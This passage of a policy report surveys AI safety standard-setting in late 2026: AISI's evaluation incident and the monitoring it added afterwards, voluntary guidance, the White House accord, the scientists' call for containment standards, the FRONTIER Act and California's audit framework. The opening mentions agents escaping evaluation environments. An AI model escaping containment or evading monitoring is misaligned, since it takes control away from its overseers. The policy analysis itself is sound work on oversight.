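The new criterion would not have prevented AISI's incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, so they didn't need to escape. Before resuming its most dangerous tests, AISI tightened that access, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. A board that reviewed only the OpenAI case would have written a rule that missed incidents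 like AISI's, which is a good reason to collect incidents from everyone before drafting.

### Standard-setting in late 2026

Most of the new official guidance was voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks now appear earlier, during development. AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it does not seek to impose requirements. This approach is close to developers' shared practice, with a public body helping to write it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes suit the job because they combine technical expertise with government status and the ability to bring people together.

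AISI's American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is part of NIST and helped write the October practices. Under those practices, companies should have outside auditors assess their controls, but they may start a training run once senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. An auditor could confirm that the leaders were satisfied, but not whether their judgment was sound.

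In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Hungarian news site Infostart, in *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), reports that the companies didn't make clear how they would implement it. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign, because he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes and not an existential risk. If he is right, clear standards would still help, because inspectors could use them to find engineering mistakes.

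Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to make the largest companies comply. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has its own. He also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

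The main federal candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. As introduced, it would also bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

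Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The rewritten bill would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hopes to get a bill from the summer passed before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give a standards centre in the Commerce Department $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules.

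California's proposal goes furthest. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for every stage from training to deployment. Licensed auditors would turn these standards into test procedures. The proposal closely resembles Hadfield and Clark's design, and Hadfield was one of the four outside advisers. It also revives the idea of state-written standards, which legislators had cut from SB 813 three months earlier.

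Legislators could start introducing bills based on these recommendations on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, it could block much of California's plan. Under Trahan's version, California could go ahead wherever its standards were stricter than the federal ones.
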